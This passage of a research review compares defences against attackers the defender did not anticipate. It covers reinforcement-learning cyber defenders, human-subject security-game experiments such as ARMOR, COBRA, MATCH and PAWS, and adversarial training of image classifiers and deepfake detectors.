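| Attacker moves every | Four-step schedule | Schedule matched to the attacker | Regret |
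|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 steps | 33 | 67 | 33 |
| 8 steps | 50 | 75 | 25 |

Against the eight-step attacker, the defender earns as many points as predicted, so the shortfall is zero. However, it would have earned 25 more if it had moved half as often.

Cadet and colleagues used five training attackers, including one that strikes at regular intervals, one that strikes in bursts and two that check before they strike. Their population method trains one defender against a changing mixture of all five, weighted towards those that beat it most often. The method counts a game as won if the defender holds the resource for more than a set share of the time. They compared this method with equal practice against all five and with iterated best response, which trains against one attacker after another.

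| Training method | Average reward, five training attackers | Average reward, seven new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialist for each attacker | 40.0 | not reported |
| Iterated best response | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| Equal practice against all five | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Population method, 50% target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Population method, 70% target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

The paper's claim of a twofold gain comes from comparing 32.3 with 14.2. The population method beats equal practice by only 5.1 points, and with the 70% target it does worse than equal practice against new attackers. Most of the benefit seems to come from mixing the attackers during training rather than from how the mixture is chosen.

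The defender trained by iterated best response did badly partly because later training overwrote what it had learned earlier. It earned 23.5 against the last attacker it trained against, almost as much as the 23.7 earned by that attacker's specialist. It earned 9.2 against the burst attacker, which it had trained against second, while the specialist for that attacker earned 42.0.

The seven new attackers were also similar to the training attackers. Four were training attackers with the interval doubled, and against these the population method averaged 40.7 and iterated best response 35.0. The other three had an interval of six steps or a burst twice as long. Against these, the population method averaged 21.2 and iterated best response −13.4, so most of the twofold gain comes from these three. The population-trained defender earned 29.6 against the regular six-step attacker and 45.9 against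 the eight-step one. These scores are close to the 33 and 50 that the fixed four-step schedule would earn, so the defender may have learned a dependable routine rather than how to adapt.

### Attackers with different goals

The attackers in PoolFlip differ in their timing but all try to take the same resource. *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) varies the attacker's goal. One attacker behaves like a ransomware gang and tries to control at least 80% of a network. The other is an "advanced persistent threat", a patient, targeted intruder that tries to get the data on a single machine. Both have the same five actions and learn by playing against the defender instead of following a script.

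The researchers trained four defenders. Two faced only one type of attacker. The other two faced a randomly chosen attacker in each round, and one of these had a separate sub-policy for each type. The defenders' sensors detected 60% of attacks and raised false alarms 10% of the time. A defender gained 5,000 points for eliminating the attacker and lost up to 10 for each defensive action.

On a test network of 50 machines, the two defenders trained against both ransomware and a targeted intruder did best on average, although they had practised against each attacker only about half as often as a defender trained against that attacker alone. The defender trained only against the targeted intruder had the highest mean score against that intruder but did very poorly against ransomware.

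None of the defenders performed well in absolute terms. One of the mixed-training defenders had the highest win rate, 31% against ransomware, and no defender beat the targeted intruder more than 4.6% of the time. The best overall mean reward, 383, depends on a few 5,000-point wins. When Galinkin and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the results, every defender's score was negative. They attribute this partly to the sensors they assumed.

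These results support training against each type of attacker the defender expects to meet. They do not show that mixed training makes a defender perform equally well against any type, because the two defenders trained this way never faced a third type. Only the specialist defenders faced unfamiliar attackers, and their skills carried over only in part.

### What it costs to prepare for the worst

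*The Price of Pessimism*, the earlier paper by Galinkin and colleagues, argues against automatically training a defender against the most dangerous attacker available. It compares assumptions about what the attacker knows, and finds that a learning defender prepared for the worst case can do worse than one prepared for the most probable case.

The CAGE 2 scoring shows how such a loss arises. The defender loses 1 point for restoring a user computer and 0.1 points for each step the computer stays compromised. If the attacker would stay there harmlessly and leave after five steps, restoring the computer loses 1 point to avoid losing 0.5. If the attacker is B-line, on its way to a server where an attack loses the defender 10 points per step, restoring is well worth the penalty. A defender that treats every intruder as B-line will therefore restore too often when most intruders are harmless. In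 the extreme case, a defender that restored at every step would lose 100 points in 100 steps with no attacker present, about six to seven times what Cardiff's agent lost when it did face an attacker.

Preparing for a wide range of attackers can also make a defender less effective against individual ones. In PoolFlip, the population-trained defender earned 31.1 against the five training attackers, compared with 40.0 for the specialists. The difference of 8.9 points is the defender's regret if it could have known which attacker was coming. A defender that cannot know this might try to infer the attacker's policy during the attack, though Cardiff's agent shows the risk of inferring it wrongly.

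Few of these experiments directly measure how much performance a defender loses by training for an attacker stronger than the one it faces. KEEP's scores improved against Trident's milder attackers, but Rice and colleagues did not train another defender for those attackers, so it is unknown how much better KEEP could have done. The same comparison is missing for King and colleagues' graph agent against the slow B-line.

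### What the scores measure

The audit by Rice and colleagues also shows that a CAGE 4 score depends on much besides the quality of the defence. Each use of Restore deducts 1 point, which the challenge's published reward tables omit. Against the standard attacker, this penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's loss and 40 of the 51 points that separate KEEP from H-MARL. Against Wrecker, it accounts for less than 7% of KEEP's loss. The same scoring rule therefore mainly measures prevention and sparing use of Restore in the first test, and damage in the second.

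The CAGE 4 simulator can give different scores for identical behaviour. Actions take several steps, and the simulator silently discards any order sent to a busy agent, but still applies the penalty if the order is a Restore. Rice and colleagues ran the same supervising rule twice, once sending orders immediately and once waiting until the agent was free. The agents carried out the same actions in all 100 episodes, yet the scores differed by 327 points. KEEP and H-MARL both check whether an agent is busy, so this flaw does not explain their losses to Wrecker, but it could distort results for a defender without that check. CAGE 2 does not have the problem, because its actions finish in one step.

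KEEP's score also depends on chance, because it chooses its actions partly at random and the official test fixes the random seed for the network but not for the defender. Two runs of the same policy on the same 100 scenarios differed by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place in the contest. When Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training program and retrained it from three different seeds, the results ranged from −317 to −190.

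A shortfall of 928 points is far too large for any of this to explain, but it might explain the differences of 2.70 and 4.48 points in Ramamurthy and Dhir's cross-tests. CAGE 2 scores fluctuate less than CAGE 4 scores, but their paper does not report how much the results change when the agents are retrained.

The practitioners at Hicks and colleagues' workshop expected predictable simulated attackers to produce brittle defences, and Cardiff's failure against the slow scripts supports this. The small losses from swapping B-line and Meander do not refute it, because performance against two simple scripts is weak evidence of how a defence would perform against an attacker who follows neither.

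### Language-model attackers and real networks

An attacker driven by a large language model can choose its next move from what it finds, which makes it less predictable than a script. Rice and colleagues discuss a 2026 evaluation in which Shaikh and colleagues ran attackers of this kind on CAGE 4, in six configurations over 200 episodes, with H-MARL as a defender. Shaikh and colleagues measured how far each attack progressed but do not say whether the attackers waited for one action to finish before ordering the next. If the attackers did not wait, the simulator discarded some of their orders, and they may appear weaker than they are. Rice and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure its effect.

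Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. They say that almost all the evidence for such defenders comes from simulators and small emulated networks, such as the one Nyberg and colleagues used. King and colleagues point out that before such a defender could run on a live network, someone would have to translate the simulator's simple actions into real security rules. Moving to a live network would also change the machines, the alerts and the timing, so a failure there would not necessarily be caused by the change of attacker. The Cardiff agents lost hundreds of points when only the order of the machines changed.

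## Human attackers in the laboratory and in the field

All the attackers in the tests so far have been computer programs. Researchers who study security games have also paid people to play the attacker, and most of those people did not choose the target that the standard solution predicts. Los Angeles airport already uses schedules based on that solution, so it matters how much harm the wrong predictions do.

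### The game

Most of these experiments use the same game, modelled on the airport's eight terminals. Three guards protect eight doors, and the participant picks one door to break into. If the door is unguarded, the participant receives a reward and the defender a penalty; if it is guarded, the participant receives a penalty and the defender a reward. Rewards run from 1 to 10 points and penalties from −1 to −10. The participant's points are worth money. The screen shows all the payoffs and usually the probability that each door is guarded, but not where the guards are.

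The defender's score is its expected payoff at the door each participant chooses, averaged over all participants. The score is often negative because three guards cannot cover eight doors.

The researchers set the participants' payoffs, so the defender knows them exactly. The experiments therefore test wrong assumptions about how attackers choose and, in some versions, about what they believe, but not about what they want.

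### Students against the airport's algorithm

In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) ran 2,960 of these games with 218 engineering students at the University of Southern California. Each student started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. The researchers compared the standard solution, computed by the algorithm ARMOR uses at the airport, with the maximin strategy, random guarding and a new method called COBRA.

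COBRA has two settings. The tolerance, ε, is how many points worse than the best door a participant's choice may be. The defender plans for the most harmful door within that margin, as in Gan and colleagues' robust equilibrium. Pita and colleagues set ε at 2.5 points, which left three or four doors in range. The other setting, α, is how much weight COBRA assumes people give to an even spread of guards across the doors instead of the true probabilities. With three guards and eight doors, an even spread is 37.5% per door. If a door is guarded 60% of the time and α is 0.37, COBRA assumes that people treat it as guarded about 52% of the time.

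With one set of payoffs, and with the guarding probabilities on the screen, 40 students per strategy produced these results:

| Strategy | Payoff the strategy predicts | Actual average | Students who chose a door at least as good for the defender as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard solution | 0.39 | −2.19 | 12.5% |
| COBRA (α = 0.37) | −0.30 | −0.33 | 95% |
| Maximin | −1.63 | between −1.63 and −1 | 100% |

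The standard solution's shortfall was 2.58 points, and even the maximin strategy did better. Pita and colleagues combined these results with those from a second set of payoffs and used Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing extreme values. When students had at least some information about the guards, this version of COBRA beat every other strategy (p ≤ 0.033).

The ranking changed with a third set of payoffs. When students could see the guarding probabilities, the standard solution averaged −1.5 and did significantly better than every other strategy (p ≤ 0.036). Pita and colleagues later found a value of α that gave an average of −1.35, but they chose it after seeing the first results and do not report a test of the difference.

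They had designed all three sets so that a participant's slight departure from the predicted choice could do the defender a lot of harm. The worst such departure gave the defender −4.56 in the first set and −3.16 in the third, which may be why COBRA's extra caution helped in one and not the other. A fourth set was zero-sum, so the attacker's mistakes could only help the defender. In that set, the standard and maximin strategies were identical, and allowing for mistakes brought no benefit.

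### When people cannot see the guards

Some students chose a door without any information about the guards. They behaved as if the guards were spread evenly, so a defender who expected this could concentrate guards on the doors that would then look most attractive. With one set of payoffs, raising α from 0 to 1 improved the defender's average from −1.46 to 0.70.

This plan depends on the attacker not watching. Concentrating the guards leaves other doors almost unprotected, and students who could see the probabilities took advantage of that. A wrong assumption about the attacker's information can therefore hurt the defender much more here than in Korzhyk and colleagues' games, where the same strategy was usually best whether or not the attacker was watching.

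In the three games that were not zero-sum, a moderate value of α worked better than zero, even though the students could see the probabilities on the screen and had no reason to guess. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to compare doors when the probabilities are all similar.

### A tie between all eight targets

The 2011 conference paper *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* introduced a defence planned for a quantal attacker. Yang et al. (2013) extended the work to seven sets of payoffs and ten defender strategies. Between 80 and 91 people played each game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each point was worth one cent.

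Yang et al. report how many people chose each target. Combined with the guarding probabilities, those counts give the defender's average payoff. For the first three sets of payoffs, the averages are:

| Payoffs | Standard solution, predicted | Standard solution, actual | Maximin | COBRA | Quantal response (λ = 0.76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 2.67 | −1.59 | −0.55 | −0.38 | 0.21 |
| Set 2 | 5.80 | −0.15 | −0.19 | 0.13 | 1.27 |
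| Set 3 | 3.12 | −0.67 | −1.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The standard solution fell short of its prediction by about 4 to 6 points. In each of these games, it made all eight targets almost equally attractive to the attacker. In set 1, every target was worth between 1.60 and 1.71 points to the participant, and rounding in the published probabilities could explain the whole difference. The predicted payoff of 2.67 depended on everyone choosing target 6, but only 23% did. Another 36% chose target 8, which had a small reward and was guarded only 7% of the time, and each of those choices gave the defender an expected payoff of −4.02.

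Those participants gave up at most about a tenth of a cent, so their choices are little evidence of irrationality. Most of the shortfall comes from assuming that an attacker who is indifferent between targets will choose the one that suits the defender. If participants had attacked the eight targets equally often, the defender would have averaged −0.84, 3.5 points below the prediction. Their preference for lightly guarded targets accounts for the remaining 0.75 points.

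The quantal strategy beat maximin in all seven sets and the standard solution in six (p ≤ 0.01 in each case, using the bootstrap-t method, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data). It did about equally well with the rationality parameter λ set to 0.76, fitted to the students' choices, and to 0.55, fitted to online workers' choices, so a moderate error in λ did little harm in these games.

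A wrong choice rule did more harm when it left a valuable target exposed. Yang et al. tested this with four more sets of payoffs and a modified quantal model that allows for people's attraction to the least guarded target. In two of the sets, the ordinary quantal strategy left a valuable target lightly guarded, and more than 10% of participants attacked it. The modified strategy guarded that target more heavily, nobody attacked it, and the defender did significantly better. In the other two sets, people also favoured the least guarded target, but the defender lost only 1 point when an attack there succeeded, and the two strategies performed about equally well.

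### Limiting the harm without predicting the choice

A defender can also avoid predicting people's choices. Pita, John and colleagues proposed one way to do this, called MATCH, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012). For each point the attacker loses by departing from the best response, MATCH limits the defender's additional loss to at most β points. It gives the same guarantee as maximin when β is zero and the standard solution when β is very large.

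In the earlier two-target game, the standard solution guards A with probability 0.6. An attacker who chooses A instead of B does no worse, but the defender loses an extra 2.8. MATCH with β = 1 guards A with probability 0.727, so choosing A instead of B reduces the attacker's payoff by 1.27 and increases the defender's loss by the same amount. The defender's loss if the attacker chooses B rises from 1.2 to 1.45. An attacker who always picks the best target switches to A only if A is worth more than about 10.7, compared with the assumed value of 6.

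COBRA has a hard cutoff, so it gives no protection against a choice slightly outside its tolerance. MATCH has no cutoff, and it allows the defender larger losses when a mistake lowers the attacker's own payoff more.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal strategy in 104 games played by 363 online workers. The first four sets of payoffs came from earlier work, and MATCH did significantly better in only two of them (p = 0.028 and 0.004), with no significant difference in the other two. The researchers chose the remaining 100 from 1,000 randomly generated sets, including some where the two strategies were similar and some where they were very different. Between 25 and 42 people played each game. At the 5% significance level, MATCH did better in 42 of these 100 games, the quantal strategy did better in 6, and 52 showed no significant difference. If the strategies were equally good,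 about five of the 100 differences would be significant by chance, so chance could explain the quantal strategy's 6 wins but not MATCH's 42.

The quantal model, with λ at 0.75, predicted people's choices poorly. A chi-squared test, which compares predicted and observed frequencies, rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 games. MATCH won 40 of those 83 games and the quantal strategy won 3. In the 17 games where the test did not reject the model, MATCH won 2 and the quantal strategy won 3. MATCH's advantage therefore came almost entirely from games where the defender's model of human choice was demonstrably wrong.

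Refitting λ did not solve the problem. Pita and colleagues took 15 of the games that MATCH had won and estimated a separate λ for each from the existing data. The estimates ranged from 0.01, which is almost random choice, to 1.39. When 41 new people played, MATCH still won 8 of the 15 games and the quantal strategy won none. Some of the apparent improvement from refitting may be chance, because the researchers selected only games that MATCH had won. The test also rejected the refitted model's predictions in all 15 games, which suggests that the formula was wrong as well as the value of λ.

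### A better model of human choice

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the random element of quantal response but changed what people are assumed to value. The ordinary quantal model assumes that people work out a target's expected payoff, which means multiplying rewards and penalties by probabilities. The new model just adds up the three numbers on the screen, each with its own weight:

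score = −9.85 × (probability of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty)

Nguyen and colleagues estimated these weights from 10 games played by 33 people. A 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of a guard lowers the score by about as much as a 2.7-point drop in reward. This trade-off is the same whether the reward is large or small, unlike in an expected payoff.

In the first of Yang et al.'s games, the ordinary quantal model predicts that about one person in eight will choose each target, because all eight have almost the same expected payoff. The weighted model captures people's reluctance to face guards. It predicts that 46% will choose target 8, which is closer to the actual 36%. But it exaggerates that reluctance, predicting that only 2% will choose the heavily guarded target 6, when 23% did.

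The chi-squared test did not reject the weighted model on 51% of the 100 sets of payoffs from the MATCH study, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Pita and colleagues had reported 17% for ordinary quantal response, with almost the same λ.

Nguyen and colleagues then recruited new participants to compare a strategy based on the weighted model with MATCH, again counting wins at the 5% level. The table includes the earlier results for ordinary quantal response:

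| Model behind the defender's strategy | Attackers and game | Model wins | MATCH wins | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | Online workers, 8 targets | 6 | 42 | 52 |
| Quantal response, refitted | Online workers, 8 targets | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Weighted model | Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Weighted model, against an improved MATCH | Online workers, 8 targets | 5 | 3 | 14 |
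| Weighted model, weights from online workers | Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Weighted model, weights from 8-target games | Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Weighted model, refitted | Online workers, 24 targets | 11 | 1 | 10 |

The improved MATCH in the fourth row measures the attacker's mistakes with the weighted score instead of the expected payoff, and uses the weighted model to choose β. With these changes, it almost caught up. Knowing what people pay attention to therefore seems to matter more than whether the defender uses that knowledge to predict their choices or to limit the harm they can do.

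With new attackers and larger games, the weights were somewhat wrong, and the advantage over MATCH shrank but did not disappear. It recovered in the 24-target games after Nguyen and colleagues refitted the weights to 388 choices. Ordinary quantal response failed much more severely. The three weights kept the same order of importance in every group, so the errors were in the size of the weights rather than in the structure of the model.

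The comparison covers 22 sets of payoffs, which Nguyen and colleagues selected partly because the competing strategies differed on them. The win counts therefore probably overstate how often the choice between strategies would matter. They also do not show how large the wins were. In 8 of the 22 games with online workers, the weighted model's advantage was less than 0.4 points.

### Experts as attackers

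The 27 experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They resemble capable attackers more than students or online workers do, and they played somewhat better. Their estimated λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers, and they had the higher expected payoff in 34 of 44 games, although only 9 of those differences were statistically significant.

The experts still did not behave as the standard solution assumes. The strategy based on the weighted model did better than the standard solution in all 22 games, and significantly so in 19. An attacker's expertise is not enough to make the standard solution safe, perhaps because experts have no more reason than anyone else to break ties in the defender's favour.

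The experts were still volunteers in a game with known payoffs, not people planning a crime. A terrorist may care about publicity, and a smuggler may know a guard, but the numbers shown in the game included neither factor. Yang et al. acknowledge that the laboratory conditions, the way choices are presented and the participants differ from those in real security work, though they expect the basic features of human choice to carry over.

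### Airports and ports

ARMOR has scheduled security at Los Angeles airport since August 2007, using the standard solution. Pita and colleagues argue from their experiments that a method like COBRA could improve ARMOR. Their conclusion would follow if the airport's estimated payoffs produced harmful ties like those in the laboratory. The experiments could not establish this because they used payoffs on a similar scale, not the airport's own values.

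The absence of attacks cannot settle the question. Suppose one schedule leaves a 1% chance of a serious attack each year and another leaves a 3% chance. The probability of ten years without such an attack is about 90% under the first and 74% under the second, so a decade without one is weak evidence about which schedule is in use, and even weaker evidence about whether the defender has the attacker's preferences, beliefs or choice rule right.

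PROTECT, which schedules United States Coast Guard patrols in ports, does not assume that attackers are perfectly rational. Rahman and colleagues describe it as the first use of quantal response in the field. In 2012, Shieh and colleagues compared its schedules with earlier ones drawn up by people and reported an analysis by a team of mock attackers. These checks can reveal a predictable patrol or an attack that the planners overlooked. But mock attackers, like the defender, have to guess what a real attacker wants, so they could make the same mistake.

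### Patrols against poachers

Defenders have a better chance of detecting a wrong attacker model in poaching because poaching happens often and leaves evidence, such as snares. Nguyen and colleagues mention forest protection and fare evasion on public transport as areas where defenders could collect enough data to fit a model of attackers' choices.

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses past patrol records to predict where poachers will strike and to plan patrols. Xu and colleagues' *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2020) reports field tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. The tests compared what rangers found in areas that the system had rated as higher risk with what they found in areas rated as lower risk. This comparison can expose a bad model, because the ratings are useless if rangers find just as much in the lower-risk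 areas.

The comparison tests the system's predictions about where poachers go, not whether PAWS patrols reduce poaching. Testing that would require a control group of similar areas with ordinary patrols. Finding more snares could mean that rangers are searching better places or that poachers are setting more.

Patrol records also leave out the snares that nobody finds. Suppose two areas contain 100 snares each, and rangers find 10 per day in whichever area they patrol. If they spend four days in one area and one day in the other, they will record 40 snares in the first and 10 in the second, so the first will look four times as dangerous. A defender who treats these counts as a measure of risk will send even more patrols to the first area, and the new records will seem to confirm that it is more dangerous. One way to discover the mistake is to send patrols to areas with low predicted risk,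 as in the field tests.

Poachers can also respond to the patrols. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises existing models for fitting attackers' past actions but ignoring how the success or failure of those actions affects later ones. Most of the laboratory results come from single attacks. Yang et al. withheld feedback until the end of the session, which made the choices easier to compare but prevented participants from learning from them. A model that fits those choices well could still fail against a poacher who moves to the next valley after losing ten snares in one.

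Recent work has not filled this gap. Rahman and colleagues (2026) test quantal strategies only against simulated attackers and cite the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues as the validation with people. Participants in those experiments chose between doors and could see every payoff, whereas an intruder in a computer network has to discover what the targets are.

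## Machine-learning models tested by new and adaptive attackers

Someone who wants to fool an image classifier has far more options than the eight doors in the guarding experiments. They can alter any of the picture's thousands of pixels, so the defender cannot list every possible attack and guard against each one. In adversarial training, the defender sets a limit on how much the attacker may change an input, then trains the model on the most harmful changes that a program can find within that limit.

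Formally, the defender looks for the model h that minimises the average, over all inputs x with correct labels y, of

max L(h(x′), y), taken over every altered input x′ in S(x).

S(x) is the set of permitted alterations and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model does. A common choice of S allows each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%, a change people barely notice. During training, a simulated attacker searches for the inner maximum, and the defender adjusts the model to reduce the loss there.

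This guarantee, like the maximin guarantee in security games, does not depend on what the attacker wants or believes. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that an attacker limited to a subset of S cannot raise the average loss above its worst case over S. But the defender has to know that worst case, so the simulated attacker must find the inner maximum. The real attack must also lie inside S.

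### Training that weakens the simulated attack

Finding the exact maximum loss for a large neural network is impractical, so early work used a shortcut. The simulated attacker calculated which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, then moved every pixel to the limit in that direction in a single step. This works well if the loss keeps rising along a straight line.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains that training can reduce the loss from a single-step attack in two ways. The model may become robust, so that no permitted change to an image does much harm. Or its loss may curve so sharply around each image that the single step goes in the wrong direction and misses the harmful changes. The training procedure does not distinguish between these outcomes.

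Tramèr and colleagues found the second outcome in models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared the one-step attack with a slower, many-step attack. The one-step attack produced about 19% as much loss as the slower one against an ordinary model, but only 7% as much against an adversarially trained model.

They then altered 10,000 test images using one model and showed them to another. The error rates include images that the models would have got wrong anyway:

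| Model under attack | Attack computed on the model itself | Strongest attack transferred from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial training | 21.4% | 31.0% |

As expected, attackers did better against the ordinary models when they had access to them. Against the adversarially trained models, they did about 10 percentage points better when they developed the attack on a different model. Adversarial training still helped, but much less than tests with the simulated attacker indicated. It cut Inception v3's error rate by 43 points when the attacker used the model itself, but by only 7.5 points when the attacker used a different one.

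As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues added training images that had been altered using other, fixed models. The model being trained cannot weaken those attacks. One of their models won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, where it faced other entrants' attacks. Their theoretical guarantee covers future transferred attacks only if these are not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training.

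### A loss that leads the attacker away from errors

A simulated attacker can also maximise its objective and still miss inputs that the model gets wrong. The defender wants to prevent wrong answers, but an answer is either right or wrong, so a count of errors has no useful gradient to guide the search. Most adversarial training therefore uses a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that maximising this substitute need not produce a wrong answer.

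Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and an attacker is choosing between two changes to an image. The first leaves the model almost completely undecided, with a probability of 0.11% for the correct class and at most 0.10% for any other. The model's answer is still correct, but the loss is 6.8. The second change makes the model answer wrongly, with 51% for a wrong class and 49% for the correct one, but the loss is 0.71. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first change and reports that the model survived.

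Under the usual objective, an image whose worst-case loss is below 0.69 is still safe from every permitted change, because a wrong answer leaves the correct class with a probability of at most 50%, which means a loss of at least 0.69. For other images, the defender cannot tell from the high loss whether any change causes an error. Such cases are common because adversarially trained models misclassify many altered images.

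Robey and colleagues correct the attacker's objective in adversarial training. Their attacker maximises the margin by which some wrong class beats the correct one, which is positive exactly when the model's answer is wrong, while the defender still minimises the ordinary loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, their attack matched AutoAttack, a strong combination of existing attacks. Models trained with it were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, without the usual decline in robustness late in training.

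### Attacks outside the trained set

Even a perfect search covers only the permitted changes. Dai and colleagues measured what happens when the attacker has more options. They trained models against changes of at most 0.5 in straight-line distance. They then let the attacker use either those changes or one new kind, whichever worked on a given image. ImageNette is a ten-class selection from ImageNet.

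| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, with penalty | ImageNette | ImageNette, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 88.5% | 85.2% | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Attack used in training | 66.7% | 67.4% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| Recolouring also allowed | 66.5% | 67.3% | 72.2% | 75.3% |
| Changes up to twice the size | 34.7% | 40.7% | 79.1% | 80.4% |
| Slight warping also allowed | 0.8% | 34.4% | 1.3% | 18.0% |
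| All the tested attacks | 0.3% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 6.8% |

On CIFAR-10, letting the attacker recolour images barely lowered the accuracy of the ordinary adversarially trained model, but letting the attacker warp them pushed accuracy far below the 10% expected from guessing. Doubling the limit on the size of the attacker's changes lowered accuracy by 32 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on ImageNette. The drop was probably smaller on ImageNette because its images are larger, so the same total change alters each pixel less. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the new attack and the data, and accuracy against the attack used in training does not predict it. The ImageNette model was more accurate than the CIFAR-10 model against the attack it was trained on, but no more accurate against warping.

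Dai and colleagues define variation as the largest difference that a set of permitted changes to an image can make to the model's internal features, averaged over images. They prove that the extra loss from an unforeseen attack is at most a constant times the variation over the attacker's real set of changes. The defender does not know that set, but can reduce variation over the set used in training, which helps if the two variations are related. Dai and colleagues prove that they are related for certain linear models, and found a similar pattern in one neural network. They concede that the bound can be loose.

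The columns marked "with penalty" show the effect of adding variation to the training objective. Accuracy against warping on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.8% to 34.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 3.3 points. The drop on unaltered images was larger, almost 10 points, for a model trained against small changes to every pixel, whose accuracy against all the attacks rose from 2.5% to 12.6%.

These figures are shortfalls. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, come closer to measuring regret. Their score divides a model's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy they could get by training against that attack, over six strengths of attack. A score of 50 means that the model is half as accurate as an informed defender's models. They trained against changes to every pixel and tested on six other kinds of attack, including simulated fog and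 snow:

| Largest pixel change in training (brightness levels) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against the trained attack | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training against the expected attack tripled the model's score against six other attacks. Stronger training raised the score against the expected attack but lowered it against the other six, so a defender who tested only with the expected attack would have chosen a worse defence. The best average score against the six other attacks was 50.7, from a model trained with a limit on total change.

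*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), a later, rewritten version of the paper, uses eight attacks and measures plain accuracy. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, from 0% to 38.9% against small pixel changes and from 1.6% to 10.0% against the eight unforeseen attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76.1% to 54.5%. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network trained on far more images but without adversarial training, scored 0% against the pixel changes and 19.2% against the unforeseen attacks. Better general training may therefore protect against surprises that adversarial training misses, although the two networks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

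*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of identical design. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate, so a defender who trains a model for attacks that never come loses accuracy.

Two papers from 2026 report better results against unfamiliar attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a program that cleans images before they are classified. Its developers tuned it against small pixel changes, and classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.1% and 73.6% against two attacks that limited their changes in other ways. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector for altered images. The detector was trained on examples of two attacks and was between 93.5% and 97.5% accurate on four others, although an older method did slightly better on one of them. The developers ran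 both tests themselves, and the second used images made to fool only the classifier. An attacker who also tried to fool the detector could do better. *Position* (2024), a paper on unforeseen attacks, says researchers know little about which other attacks a given defence will resist, so success against four new attacks is weak evidence that a defence will resist a fifth.

### Deepfake detectors and several mismatches at once

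In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) simultaneously varied the attack, the model the attacker used to prepare it, and the source of the images. They trained five detectors to tell real faces from synthetic ones, then retrained them on data in which a fifth of the images had been altered by one or more attacks. One attack changes the image in a single step, one does so in several, and one also alters the image's frequency patterns, which some detectors rely on.

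Averages calculated from their results for individual detectors show how the choice of attack matters when the images and detector design match. The figures are the percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified:

| Attack used in retraining | Tested with one-step attack | Tested with multi-step attack | Tested with frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 99.6% | 85.8% |
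| One-step | 0.4% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| Multi-step | 31.1% | 0.1% | 29.5% |
| Frequency | 32.1% | 52.3% | 1.4% |

Each detector almost completely resisted the attack it was trained on but only partly resisted the others. Those unfamiliar attacks still succeeded less often than they did against a detector without adversarial training.

The protection largely disappeared when the images came from a different collection. Averaged over all three attacks, the misclassification rates were:

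| Attack used in retraining | Same image source, same model | Same source, different model | Different source, same model | Different source, different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| One-step | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Multi-step | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| Frequency | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
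| All three, prepared on all five models | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

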